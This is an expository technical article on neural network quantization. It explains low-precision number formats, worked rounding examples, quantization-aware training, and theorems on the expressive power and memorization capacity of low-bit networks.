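# Quantization and Low Precision: What Neural Networks Can Represent and What They Learn

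## Low-precision numbers and three questions about a network

Quantization replaces the numbers inside a neural network with the nearest members of a small fixed set, so that each number takes fewer bits to store and less computation to multiply. A model with a billion weights takes up four gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and half a gigabyte at 4 bits. Engineers use quantization to fit networks onto phones and to run large language models on fewer or smaller chips. The rounded network differs slightly from the one that was trained. Theorists study the effects of rounding by proving which functions a low-precision network can compute at all, while engineers round particular models and measure the errors.

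A network consists of units. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) define a unit as a function that computes a weighted sum of its inputs x, z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and applies a nonlinear function f to z. Training sets the weights w and the bias b. The output f(z) is the unit's activation. The most common f, the ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A layer is a row of units that take the same inputs, and its activations are the next layer's inputs. The weights are therefore fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input.

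### Number formats

A fixed-point number is an integer times a scale that many numbers share, so the available values are evenly spaced. Int8 and int4 are 8-bit and 4-bit integers. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that picks a power of two, and a mantissa that places the value between that power and the next. The gaps between floating-point values double at every power of two. Float32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Bfloat16 keeps the 8 exponent bits but cuts the mantissa to 7, so it covers the same range far more coarsely. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed two float8 encodings: E4M3, with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2, with 5 and 2.

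| Format | Bits | Distinct finite values | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 32 | 4,278,190,079 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 65,279 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float8, E5M2 | 8 | 247 | 57,344 |
| float8, E4M3 | 8 | 253 | 448 |
| int8 | 8 | 256 | 127 × scale |
| int4 | 4 | 16 | 7 × scale |
| ternary (−1, 0, 1) | about 1.6 | 3 | 1 × scale |
| binary (−1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 × scale |

The float8 counts fall short of 256 because some bit patterns stand for special results. E4M3 uses two patterns for NaN ("not a number", the outcome of an undefined operation) and two for zero. E5M2 uses six more for infinities and further NaNs. Integer formats often lose a value as well, because symmetric schemes drop the lowest integer to make the grid the same on both sides of zero. This leaves 15 values at 4 bits. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025), on a language model for personal devices,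 keeps all sixteen, from −8 to 7.

Two formats with nearly the same number of values can still suit different data. If int8 is scaled to reach 448, the maximum of E4M3, its steps are 3.5 wide and it rounds 1 to 0. E4M3 has values as small as 2⁻⁹. For data between −1 and 1, int8 can be scaled to that range and is then more precise over most of it. Its steps are 0.008 wide everywhere, while E4M3 steps just below 1 are 0.0625 wide.

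A format's name also does not fully specify its behaviour. *Unit Scaling* (2023) lists two competing float8 designs with a 4-bit exponent, whose largest exponents are 7 and 8. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalog of formats with test values, reports that even within E4M3, some software converts 1000 to 448 and other software converts it to NaN. The industry specification permits both.

### One rounding by hand

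Suppose a unit has weights 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4, with no bias or nonlinearity, and its weights are stored in symmetric 4-bit fixed point. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recipe, which sets the scale to s = c / (2^(B−1) − 1), where c is the largest magnitude in the group and B is the number of bits. Here c is 0.9 and B is 4, so s = 0.9/7, or about 0.129. Dividing the weights by s gives 7, −1.56 and 3.11, which round to 7, −2 and 3. Multiplying these integers by s gives 0.9, −0.257 and 0.386.

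For the input (1, 1, 1), the original unit outputs 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.10 and the rounded unit outputs 1.03. A chip can compute the rounded output by adding the integers, 7 − 2 + 3 = 8, and multiplying by s once at the end, which accounts for much of the saving in arithmetic.

The effect of rounding depends on the input. On (1, 1, −4), the original and rounded units both output exactly −0.9, because the errors in the last two weights cancel. On (0, 1, 0), the rounded unit outputs −0.257 instead of −0.2, an error of more than a quarter of the original value.

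No weight here moved by more than half a step, about 0.064, and no weight within the grid's range can. Outliers make this bound useless. Adding a fourth weight of 9.0 to the group increases the scale to 1.29, so 0.9 rounds up to 1.29 and both −0.2 and 0.4 round to zero. One remedy is to keep the scale small and clip the outlier to the end of the grid. As Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) describe in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, a larger scale reduces clipping error but increases rounding error. The other remedy is to give smaller groups of weights their own scales. *MobileMoE* (2026), on language models for phones, uses one scale for every 32 weights. If each scale takes 16 bits, a group takes 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, slightly more than "4-bit" suggests.

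### Where precision can drop

Weights are the simplest quantity to round because they are all known before the model runs. An engineer can measure the rounding error once and train the model further to compensate for it. Activations depend on the input, so the engineer has to choose their scales in advance, usually by running sample data through the network. An unusual input can then produce activations outside the grid's range.

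Each unit on the chip also keeps a running sum. Three products of 127 × 127 add up to 48,387, which is too large for a signed 16-bit integer, so int8 hardware typically uses 32 bits for the sum, as Nagel and colleagues explain. In floating point, the order of addition can change the sum. E4M3 values just above 16 are 2 apart, so 16 + 1 falls halfway between 16 and 18, and the standard tie-breaking rule rounds it to 16. Adding another 1 gives 16 again. Adding the two 1s together first gives 2, and 16 + 2 is 18.

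This matters for theory as well as for chips. *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2024) studies networks that compute each weighted sum exactly and round once at the end. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that round after every multiplication and addition, with the additions done in any order. Both papers study universal representation, the ability to compute exactly, given enough neurons, every function between the format's finite sets of inputs and outputs, but a proof for one kind of arithmetic does not settle the question for the other.

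Transformer language models also keep an attention cache. It stores vectors for each token (a word or piece of a word) already processed, which the model reuses when it computes later tokens. Rounding the cache saves memory on long texts, but an error in one entry can affect every token that follows.

Gradients, the derivatives used to adjust the weights, are needed only during training. Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E5M2 for gradients and E4M3 for weights and activations. Storing weights coarsely can also erase small updates. The weight that became 0.386 above is stored as the integer 3. An update of 0.001 is far less than half a step, so rounding returns the weight to 3 each time, even after a thousand such updates. Hao and colleagues describe a partial remedy called stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the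 unrounded value. With stochastic rounding, the update of 0.001 has about a 0.8% chance of moving the weight one full step.

A finding about one of these quantities is weak evidence about the others because their errors behave differently. Weight errors stay constant, activation errors vary with the input, cache errors can build up over a long text, and gradient errors affect which weights training reaches. For this kind of reason, *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) sorts its methods by what they round. The savings also depend on what is rounded. According to Nagel and colleagues, moving from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers reduces memory by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, but the factor of 16 requires both weights and activations to be low-bit.

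Common labels hide the distinction. *QUASAR* (2026), which compares released 4-bit models, includes a version of Qwen3.5-4B labeled W4A16, meaning 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and a version of Muse-Glimmer-30B labeled W4A4, whose activations are also 4-bit. People call both models "4-bit". During its last training phase, *MobileMoE* combines int4 weights, int8 activations and float32 gradients.

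### Rounding after training, during it, or throughout

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the numbers in a trained network. It needs little or no data and no retraining. The calculation with 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4 is a small example.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. It keeps a high-precision copy of the weights, called the latent weights. At each step it rounds them, runs the network on the rounded values, measures the error, and applies the correction to the latent weights. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, which would stop learning, so QAT usually treats the derivative as one. This is called the straight-through estimator. The chip normally still computes in a wide format, using values rounded to the coarse grid. QAT tends to be a short extra phase at the end of training. For MobileLLM-Pro it used 80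 billion tokens, about 5% of the number used in full-precision training.

Training in low-precision arithmetic is also meant to make training itself more efficient. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) distinguishes native quantized training from QAT by how each treats gradients. Native quantized training rounds weights, activations and gradients, which speeds up both the forward pass (computing the output) and the backward pass (computing the gradients). QAT keeps the gradients in high precision and helps only the forward pass. *Attn-QAT* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that developers typically use native low-bit training to build models from scratch. For example, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit floating-point format.

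Micikevicius and colleagues simulated float8 training by rounding values to float8 and then doing the arithmetic in 16 bits. This tested whether training tolerates the format, but not whether the format speeds it up.

### Existence, training and new inputs

In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Jeremy Bernstein divided machine learning into three questions: whether some network in the chosen family fits the data, whether we can find it, and whether it does well on unseen data. The same questions apply to low-bit networks, except that every weight must lie on the grid.

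The expressive power of a kind of network is the set of functions it can compute under some choice of weights. One can prove that a suitable network exists by writing down its weights, without any training. Trainability is whether a practical training method finds such weights. Generalization is performance on inputs that were not in the training data.

The exclusive-or function, XOR, is small enough to illustrate all three questions by hand. It takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A single unit cannot compute it, so the network needs two layers. Jurafsky and Martin give one whose weights and biases are all −2, −1, 0 or 1, the range of a signed 2-bit integer. They set those numbers by hand and point out that real networks learn theirs. Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, gives a version with binary weights, whose hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂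 = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Their sum is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which for bits is XOR, so a binary network for XOR exists. If the output adds h₁ and h₂, two of the sixteen possible settings of the four binary weights compute XOR.

Suppose gradient descent is used to find one of those two networks, starting one weight away, with h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), this starting network outputs 0, 1, 2 and 2, where XOR is 0, 1, 1 and 0. If the loss is half the squared error, summed over the four inputs, and the ReLU has slope zero at zero, the derivative for the wrong weight is 3. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves that weight from 1 to 0.7, which is the right direction. But if the computer stores only binary weights, 0.7 rounds back to 1. The other weights move less, or not at all, so they also round back. Every later step is therefore identical, and training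 makes no progress.

The same procedure succeeds with latent weights. The latent copy of the wrong weight goes to 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and then −0.2. The rounded weight flips to −1 on the fourth step, and the network then computes XOR.

Generalization can fail when (1, 1) is held out of the training data for testing. Suppose the latent weights start at 0.9 and 0.9 for h₁ and at 0.25 and −0.9 for h₂. The network then outputs 2 on (1, 0), where the correct output is 1. After three training steps, the 0.25 has become −0.05, its rounded weight flips, and the network fits all three training inputs perfectly. Its hidden units are now ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and it outputs 2 instead of 0 on the held-out input (1, 1). Full-precision training could also have stopped at these four weights, since they are available in float32 and fit the same three examples there, so the coarse weights did not cause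 this failure.

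## Can a network with rounded arithmetic compute any function?

Networks with real-number weights and exact arithmetic can approximate any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Mathematicians have known this result, the universal approximation theorem, since around 1990. For every error ε above zero, some network stays within ε of f at every point of the set. One hidden layer is enough if the activation function is not a polynomial. With more layers, any continuous activation function works unless its graph is a straight line.

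This theorem does not cover networks run on a computer, because its proofs assume that weights can be any real number and that every sum and product is exact. A number format contains only finitely many numbers, and computers round the results of arithmetic. A network that can output only 255 different values also cannot approximate a function with infinitely many values arbitrarily closely. The goal becomes universal representation, which means that some network computes each possible function from the finite set of inputs to the finite set of outputs. With two inputs and a 3-bit grid of seven values, there are 49 possible inputs and 7⁴⁹ possible functions.

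### Rounded weights, exact arithmetic

Ding, Liu and colleagues showed in *On the Universal Approximability and Complexity Bounds of Quantized ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) that ReLU networks can be universal approximators with only two weight values, 1/2 and −1/2, as long as the activations have unlimited precision.

The main idea is to replace each real-valued weight with a small network. Suppose the original network multiplies a positive input by 0.3. A ReLU unit with weight 1/2 halves a positive number. Two halvings in a row give a quarter of the input, four give a sixteenth, and adding them gives 5/16, or 0.3125. Longer chains give a better approximation, and with chains of up to t halvings the error stays below 2⁻ᵗ. A mirrored copy, which starts with −1/2, handles negative inputs.

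Ding and colleagues then build up to general functions. Let g be the tent function on the interval from 0 to 1, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. ReLU units can compute g exactly, and x − g(x)/4 roughly approximates x². Its worst error is 1/16, for instance at x = 1/4, where it gives 1/8 instead of 1/16. Subtracting g(g(x))/16 cuts the error by a factor of four, as does each further term of this kind. Squares can be combined into products, because 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y², and products into polynomials. Polynomials patched together over small regions approximate any function on the unit cube whose derivatives, up to some order, are at most 1.

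All this depends on exact activations, because a number needs more bits each time it is halved. Networks with rounded activations cannot reach arbitrary accuracy, so Ding and colleagues left them out of their analysis. That objection does not apply if the target is the best output the grid allows.

### A fixed-point network as a lookup table

In their paper on fixed-point arithmetic, Park and colleagues take that target and round nearly everything. Their grid consists of the numbers k/s, where s is a fixed whole number and k is an integer from −(2ᵖ − 1) to 2ᵖ − 1, which takes p + 1 bits. Values are rounded to the nearest grid point, with ties rounded away from zero, and values beyond either end of the grid are clipped to that end. The weights lie on the grid. The biases are also multiples of 1/s but can be as large as needed, because engineers often store biases in more bits than weights.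 Each weighted sum is rounded once, and the result is rounded again after the activation function.

The proof is easiest to follow with ReLU on a small grid. Setting s = 2 and p = 2 gives the seven values −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Suppose the network has one input x and should compute a function f with f(1) = −1.5.

1. Two units compute ReLU(1 − x) and ReLU(x − 1). Their sum is 0 when x = 1, and at least 0.5 at the other six inputs.
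2. A unit in the next layer computes ReLU(0.5 − sum). This is a pulse, equal to 0.5 at x = 1 and to 0 everywhere else.
3. Three copies of the pulse, each with weight −1, add up to −1.5 at x = 1 and to 0 elsewhere.
4. The network does the same for the other six inputs and adds up the results. For any x only one pulse is on, so the output is exactly f(x).

With several inputs, the sum in step 1 runs over all of them, and it is zero only if every input matches. Rounding changes none of the values, because they already lie on the grid. Clipping can reduce a large distance such as 2.5 to 1.5, but 1.5 is still large enough to turn the pulse off.

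The resulting network is a lookup table with one entry for every possible combination of input values. On this grid, it has 49 entries for two inputs and 7ᵈ for d inputs. The next section discusses this exponential growth.

Other activation functions need a more general version. Park and colleagues require the rounded activation function to reach its highest or lowest value at one end of the grid and stay there, as the flat half of ReLU does in the example. Every function that only rises or only falls meets this condition unless rounding makes it constant. GELU, SiLU and Mish, which are smooth relatives of ReLU, also meet it. One more layer converts the pulse into the difference between any two outputs of the activation function. The remaining question is whether weighted sums of those differences can reach every value on the grid.

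A network with rounded arithmetic can compute any function if two outputs of its activation function are one grid step apart, because copies of that step add up to any height. Sigmoid, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, meets this condition even on a grid of whole numbers. It outputs 0.27 at −1 and 0.5 at 0, which round to 0 and 1. The proof covers ReLU on every grid that contains the number 1, and sigmoid, GELU, SiLU and Mish at 4 bits or more. It also covers SoftPlus, another smooth relative of ReLU, at 5 bits or more and on some 4-bit grids.

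Quantized networks do not always meet the requirement that the grid contain 1, which for int8 means that s is at most 127. When Park and colleagues applied PyTorch's standard int8 post-training quantization to three trained networks, s ranged from 125 to 480 in the image classifier ResNet18 and from 12 to 638 in the language model DistilBERT. At s = 480, the largest weight the grid allows is about 0.26. When the grid lacks 1, s copies of a unit, each with weight 1/s, can replace one unit with weight 1. This could fail in the first layer, since a network does not usually receive several copies of its input, but the first layers they measured did have 1 on the grid.

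For a continuous function f, the network can output f(x) rounded to the grid at every grid input x, which is the most accurate output that format allows.

### Activation functions that fail

Exact arithmetic rules out only straight-line activation functions, but fixed-point arithmetic rules out more. To find out which, Park and colleagues look at the last layer, which multiplies activation outputs by weights, adds a bias and rounds. If the rounded sums miss part of the grid whatever the bias, then no network with a hidden layer can compute a function that takes every value on the grid, not even f(x) = x.

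The counterexample is the activation function 5s × Hardtanh(x), where Hardtanh clips its input to the range from 0 to 1. For an input k/s in that range, the function returns 5s × k/s = 5k. Multiplying by a weight m/s gives 5km/s, which is 5km grid steps of size 1/s. Every product, and so every sum of products, is therefore a multiple of five steps. A bias shifts all the sums by the same amount, so they still differ by multiples of five steps.

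If s = 1 and p = 3, the grid is the whole numbers from −7 to 7. With a bias of 0, the last layer can produce −5, 0 and 5, and also −7 and 7, because larger sums are clipped to the ends of the grid. Other biases give different values, but never more than five of the fifteen. A finer grid does not help, because the factor s in the activation function cancels the gain from finer weights.

A network with no hidden layer can compute f(x) = x with a single weight of 1. But its output can only rise or only fall as x increases, so it cannot compute the function that swaps neighbouring grid values, sending −7 to −6, −6 to −7, and so on up the grid. That function outputs every grid value, so no network with this activation function can compute it, whatever its depth.

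The common activation functions don't have this defect. The necessary condition is also sufficient for any activation function that fits the pulse construction and rounds to 0 somewhere on the grid.

### Rounding a network that already works

The real-valued network from the classical theorem may not work after its weights are rounded, because rounding can reverse a network's answer. Park and colleagues constructed an example with 4s + 1 inputs and four kinds of ReLU unit. Its output is the sum of the units, weighted by the multipliers shown here.

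| Hidden unit | Multiplier in the output | Before rounding: all inputs 1 | Before rounding: all inputs −1 | After rounding: all inputs 1 | After rounding: all inputs −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ minus 2s inputs weighted 1/(4s) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −x₁ plus 4s inputs weighted 1/(4s) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −x₁ plus 2s inputs weighted 1/(2s) | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −x₁ plus s inputs weighted 1/(2s) | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
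| **Output** | | **1** | **−1** | **−1** | **1** |

A weight of 1/(4s) is a quarter of a grid step and rounds to 0. A weight of 1/(2s) is half a step, and the tie rule rounds it up to a full step, 1/s. The third unit has 2s weights of 1/(2s). Each is off by only 1/(2s), but the errors are all in the same direction and add up to 1. A finer grid does not solve the problem, because such a network exists for every s, with more inputs as the grid gets finer.

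The example is built so that its rounding errors add up. In a trained network the errors usually have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the example doesn't show how large the total error typically is. It does show that universal representation can't be proved just by rounding the networks from the classical theorem. Another network on the same grid gives the right answers, and the lookup-table construction finds it, but its weights are not rounded versions of the weights in the example.

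### Rounding as a source of nonlinearity

In exact arithmetic, a network whose activation function is the identity, f(z) = z, can compute only a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, however many layers it has. Rounding changes this by making the layers nonlinear. Consider a layer that computes 0.5x and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of 0.5, with ties rounded up. An input of 1 gives 0.5. An input of 0.5 gives 0.25, which is halfway between 0 and 0.5 and so rounds up to 0.5. Doubling the input from 0.5 to 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the layer is not linear.

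Park and colleagues prove that on every grid that contains 1, fixed-point networks with the identity activation function can represent every function. They attribute this to round-off error in general, but their construction uses only clipping. On the seven-value grid, suppose one layer computes x + 1.5 and the next subtracts the result from 1.5. If x is 1, the first layer gets 2.5 and clips it to 1.5, so the second layer outputs 0. If x is −1, the first layer outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1. For all seven inputs, the two layers compute ReLU(−x) without a nonlinear activation function, and the pulse construction can proceed from there.

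Rounding makes floating-point addition nonlinear even without clipping. In E4M3, where 16 + 1 rounds back to 16, adding 16 and then subtracting it sends 1 to 0 but 2 to 2. Park and colleagues prove that floating-point networks with the identity activation function are also universal over a wide range of inputs.

This has little obvious engineering use, since a ReLU takes almost no compute. It matters for theory because a limit proved for exact arithmetic, such as that linear networks can compute only linear functions, may not hold on a chip that rounds.

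### Floating point and the order of addition

The fixed-point construction does not work unchanged in floating point because it may produce very large sums before the single rounding at the end. In floating point, a sum that is too large becomes infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN, which spreads through the rest of the network.

The earliest floating-point theorems of this kind covered networks with ReLU or a simple step function, and a later conference paper extended them to general activation functions. The original theorems and the extension both assume that the computer adds from left to right and returns the floating-point number nearest to the activation function's true value. Either assumption can fail on real hardware. Graphics processors may add in a different order, and software libraries compute functions such as tanh and GELU by approximations that do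 not always return the nearest number.

Park and colleagues drop both assumptions. They allow any rule that sets one order of addition for each number of terms, as long as the bias is added last. Four terms might be added as ((a + b) + c) + d or as (a + b) + (c + d). For any such rule and any activation function that meets two conditions, they construct a four-layer network that computes the target function exactly. One condition is mild. The activation function must return 0 for some input and values of moderate size for others.

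The other condition, which Park and colleagues call distinguishability, is that for any two different inputs, some choice of weights and bias gives them different activations in the first layer. If no choice does, the later layers receive the same values for both inputs, so no network can give them different outputs.

Cosine works as an activation function in exact arithmetic, but it fails this test even with perfect rounding. Suppose a float16 network takes inputs between −8192 and 8192 and must separate 0 from the smallest positive number, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A huge weight would separate them, but it would also send the larger inputs to infinity, and the cosine of infinity is NaN. With any weight small enough to avoid this, the tiny input changes the sum only when the bias is very close to 0, where the cosine curve is so flat that both results round to 1. A float16 cosine network therefore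 cannot compute any function on this range that has different values at these two inputs.

Common activation functions meet the condition. With accurate rounding, sigmoid networks can represent every function on all finite inputs. For ReLU, GELU, sine and several others, the proof covers inputs up to about a quarter of the format's largest number, which leaves room to avoid overflow. The covered formats include 8-bit ones, such as the E4M3 variant with a largest exponent of 7 and therefore a largest number of 240.

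The proof also covers inexact activation functions, with errors of up to 10 units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. Errors this large can make outputs that should differ equal, so the proof for sigmoid and tanh then needs at least 7 mantissa bits, which bfloat16 has. This matters less for float8, which has so few values that a lookup table can hold the correctly rounded output for each one.

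The result guarantees that for each order of addition, some network computes f, but not that one set of weights computes f under every order. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a model moved to a chip that adds in a different order, or one run on hardware whose order changes between runs.

### One bit or 1.58 bits

Zhang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models*, argues that a model needs at least 1.58 bits per weight to approximate any continuous function. This is log₂ 3, the number of bits needed for a weight with three possible values. Zhang studies models with an attention module, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input, followed by a feed-forward ReLU network. According to Zhang's theorems, such models can approximate any continuous function if they have more than one bit per weight, but there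 is a function that no one-bit model can approximate well, whatever its width and depth.

This appears to contradict the fixed-point results. Park and colleagues prove that binary weights suffice for universal representation with ReLU, sigmoid, GELU and the other activation functions they list, under the same conditions as before.

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of the two values. Zhang uses one-bit weights of 0 and 1, while Park and colleagues use −1 and 1. With weights 0 and 1, no unit's output in a feed-forward ReLU network can fall when an input rises, because at every layer the weighted sums can only rise or stay level, and ReLU preserves this. Such a network cannot compute −x. On the range from −1 to 1, its error must be at least 1 somewhere, because the target falls from 1 at the left end to −1 at the right end, while the network's output is at least as high at the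 right end as at the left. Biases don't help, since they only shift the sums. Allowing a weight of −1 removes this limitation, and the binary XOR network in the previous section relied on one.

A small example shows that Zhang's negative result does not extend to weights of −1 and 1, at least for an ordinary feed-forward network, although Zhang says it does. Zhang's hard target is a bump that equals 1 when the first input x₁ is 0 and equals 0 when |x₁| > 0.5. Setting the negative constant c in its formula to −4 makes the bump smooth. In the example, four hidden units compute ReLU(x₁) twice and ReLU(−x₁) twice, and a fifth subtracts all four from a bias of 1 and applies ReLU. Every weight is 1 or −1. The output is a tent that equals 1 at x₁ = 0 and 0 when |x₁| > 0.5. It stays within about 0.23 of the bump everywhere, but by Zhang's theorem the gap should be at least 1.

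Zhang's error is to assert without proof that the one-bit network outputs only −1, 0 or 1 on inputs whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1, and that it outputs 0 when every input is 0. Neither has to be true of a network with biases. The tent outputs 1 at zero, and a unit that adds two inputs of 1 outputs 2.

*Quantization and Approximation of Neural Networks* (Na, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that one-bit ReLU networks with exact arithmetic can approximate all functions with bounded derivatives on the unit cube, and extends it to data that lie on curved surfaces. The ReLU there is multiplied by 1/2, which is equivalent to using weights of 1/2 and −1/2. The 2018 theorem of Ding and colleagues uses the same two values, so it was in this sense already a one-bit theorem.

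The binary construction of Park and colleagues allows the biases to have higher precision than the weights. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(1 − x) has weight −1 and bias 1, and the bias sets the location of the cell. The number of copies sets the height of each pulse. In exact arithmetic, high-precision biases are convenient but not essential, since the networks in Na have one-bit biases as well as one-bit weights and build larger constants by adding up many units.

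Both constructions also allow missing links, so a unit can take input from only some of the values in the previous layer. A missing link acts as a weight of 0. A network that had to store whether each possible link is −1, 1 or absent would be storing ternary weights, at 1.58 bits each. Links between hidden units don't need the third value, because a unit can take in two copies of an unwanted value with opposite signs, which cancel. This requires extra units.

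Zhang's positive result for ternary weights also holds, because ternary weights include −1 and 1 and the one-bit theorems therefore cover them. Zhang's own proof, however, has an error. It represents the function x by a single unit whose weight is 1 for positive inputs and a different value for negative ones, but a network's weights cannot change with its input. Two units with fixed weights can represent x, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

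Zhang applies the same unproved assertion to attention too, without a separate argument. The argument about rising outputs does not carry over directly, because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. In an appendix, Zhang uses this to build x² exactly from one attention module whose parameters are all 0 or 1, and x² falls as x goes from −1 to 0.

Part of the claim still holds if the inputs are nonnegative and the biases are 0 or 1. Every quantity inside Zhang's attention module is then nonnegative and cannot fall as an input rises, and the same is true of their products and of the feed-forward layers that follow. The bump drops from 1 at x₁ = 0 to 0 at x₁ = 1, but the model's output cannot fall, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere. This argument fails with a bias of −1, because attention can then compute (x − 1)², which falls from 1 to 0 over the same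 range.

The repaired argument still does not apply to the language models in Zhang's title. Zhang's attention uses ReLU, but ordinary transformers use softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. When one token's score rises, the shares of all the others fall. If token A has the value 1, token B has the value 0, and B's score rises with x, then the output falls as x rises, even without negative weights.

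Zhang also trained small language models at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits and found that the one-bit versions did far worse than the trend among the others suggests. Poor results after training can come from the training method as easily as from a limit on what the network can express. The experiments also did not include a ternary model, which would fall between one and two bits.

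## How many weights a low-bit network needs

The universality proofs allow as many neurons as a construction requires, but when a network's size is fixed, low precision limits what it can compute. A counting argument gives this limit and shows how extra weights can make up for lower precision.

### Counting the settings

Suppose a network has fixed wiring and W weights of b bits each, counting biases as weights. Each weight has at most 2ᵇ values, so the network has at most 2^(bW) settings. Each setting computes one function, so the network can compute at most 2^(bW) different functions.

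If a network must be able to produce every yes/no labeling of N given inputs, it needs a different weight setting for each of the 2ᴺ labelings, so bW ≥ N. This holds for any activation function, activation precision, depth and training method.

A network that can memorize any yes/no labels for 60,000 images needs at least 60,000 weights at 1 bit each, or 15,000 at 4 bits. With ten possible labels, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so the 4-bit network needs at least about 50,000 weights.

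A network can meet the bound and still be unable to fit every labeling of its inputs. The binary XOR network in the first section has four 1-bit weights and four possible inputs, so bW and N are both 4. But it outputs 0 on (0, 0) whatever its weights, so it can produce at most eight of the sixteen labelings. The bound is also for arbitrary labels. Real labels usually follow patterns, and a network that captures the pattern may need far fewer weights.

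*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) extends the count to networks whose wiring can vary. Identifying the two neurons a link connects takes up to 2 log₂ U bits in a network of U neurons, so a link with a b-bit weight takes about b + 2 log₂ U bits. With 1,000 neurons, the wiring contributes about 20 bits per link and a binary weight only one. A sparse binary network can therefore hold most of its information in the choice of links, but the computer must then store the list of links too.

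### Fewer weights with more bits each

Only the product bW appears in the bound, so a network might need fewer weights if each had more bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can produce any labeling of N points with about √N weights of about √N bits each, ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as the points are not too close together. For a million points, that is roughly 1,000 weights of 1,000 bits each.

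These networks pack many labels into one weight. The first layers place the points on a line, at least 2 apart. The points are divided into about √N groups of neighbours, and each group is encoded in two integers, one for the rounded positions and one for the labels. Suppose a group has points at 2, 5, 8 and 13 with labels 1, 0, 0 and 1. In four-bit binary, the positions are 0010, 0101, 1000 and 1101, which join to make the integer 9,613. The labels join to make 1001, or 9. For an input at 8, later layers extract the positions four bits at a time, find a match at the third, and output the third label, 0. They extract the bits with the tent function that Ding and colleagues used for squaring, which reveals one more binary digit each time it folds the line in half.

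Vardi and colleagues also show that about N/B weights of B bits each are enough to fit any labeling of N points, for any B up to √N. Using more bits doesn't reduce the number of weights further, because a ReLU network with W weights can produce every labeling of at most about W² points even if its weights are arbitrary real numbers. These results hold only up to logarithmic factors, so they are too coarse to compare, say, 4-bit and 8-bit networks exactly.

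A similar budget applies to approximating functions of continuous inputs. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) summarizes earlier results for ReLU networks. For functions of d inputs with s bounded derivatives, shallow networks reach an error of ε with about (1/ε)^(d/s) weights of about log(1/ε) bits each. Very deep networks need only about the square root of that number of weights, but each weight then has about as many bits as there are weights. With two inputs, one derivative and an error of 0.01, this means about 10,000 weights of 7 bits or about 100 weights of 100 bits, ignoring constants.

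Cheng and colleagues construct networks with d + 1 hidden neurons that approximate any continuous function of d inputs on the unit cube as accurately as desired, and they prove that fewer neurons cannot do this when d is at least 2. For two inputs, the network has three hidden neurons and nine parameters. Two of the neurons locate the input on a fine grid, and the third extracts the function's value there from one enormous integer. If four grid cells have the values 3, 0, 2 and 1, the integer can be 3021, and the third neuron extracts the 2 for an input in the third cell.

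This requires a peculiar activation function whose graph encodes the digits of every integer. It also doesn't save memory. For functions of bounded slope with d inputs, the total number of bits needed to reach error ε must grow at least as fast as (1/ε)ᵈ, so with two inputs, halving the error roughly quadruples the storage. Cheng and colleagues checked their networks in exact arithmetic, using integers of up to about ten million bits.

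### The price of universality

The lookup table from the previous section uses its bits much less efficiently. For (p + 1)-bit numbers with scale s and d inputs, Park and colleagues bound its size at O(2^(2p+(p+1)d) s² d) parameters. The factor 2^((p+1)d) is for the cells, one for each possible combination of inputs, and the factor 2^(2p) s² d is for the parameters in each cell.

At 8 bits, each input has 255 possible values, so two inputs give 255², or 65,025, cells. With s = 1, the formula gives about two billion parameters, ignoring the unstated constant. This upper bound holds for every activation function the theorem covers, but a ReLU network can use fewer parameters. A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and therefore 255⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 1,887 digits.

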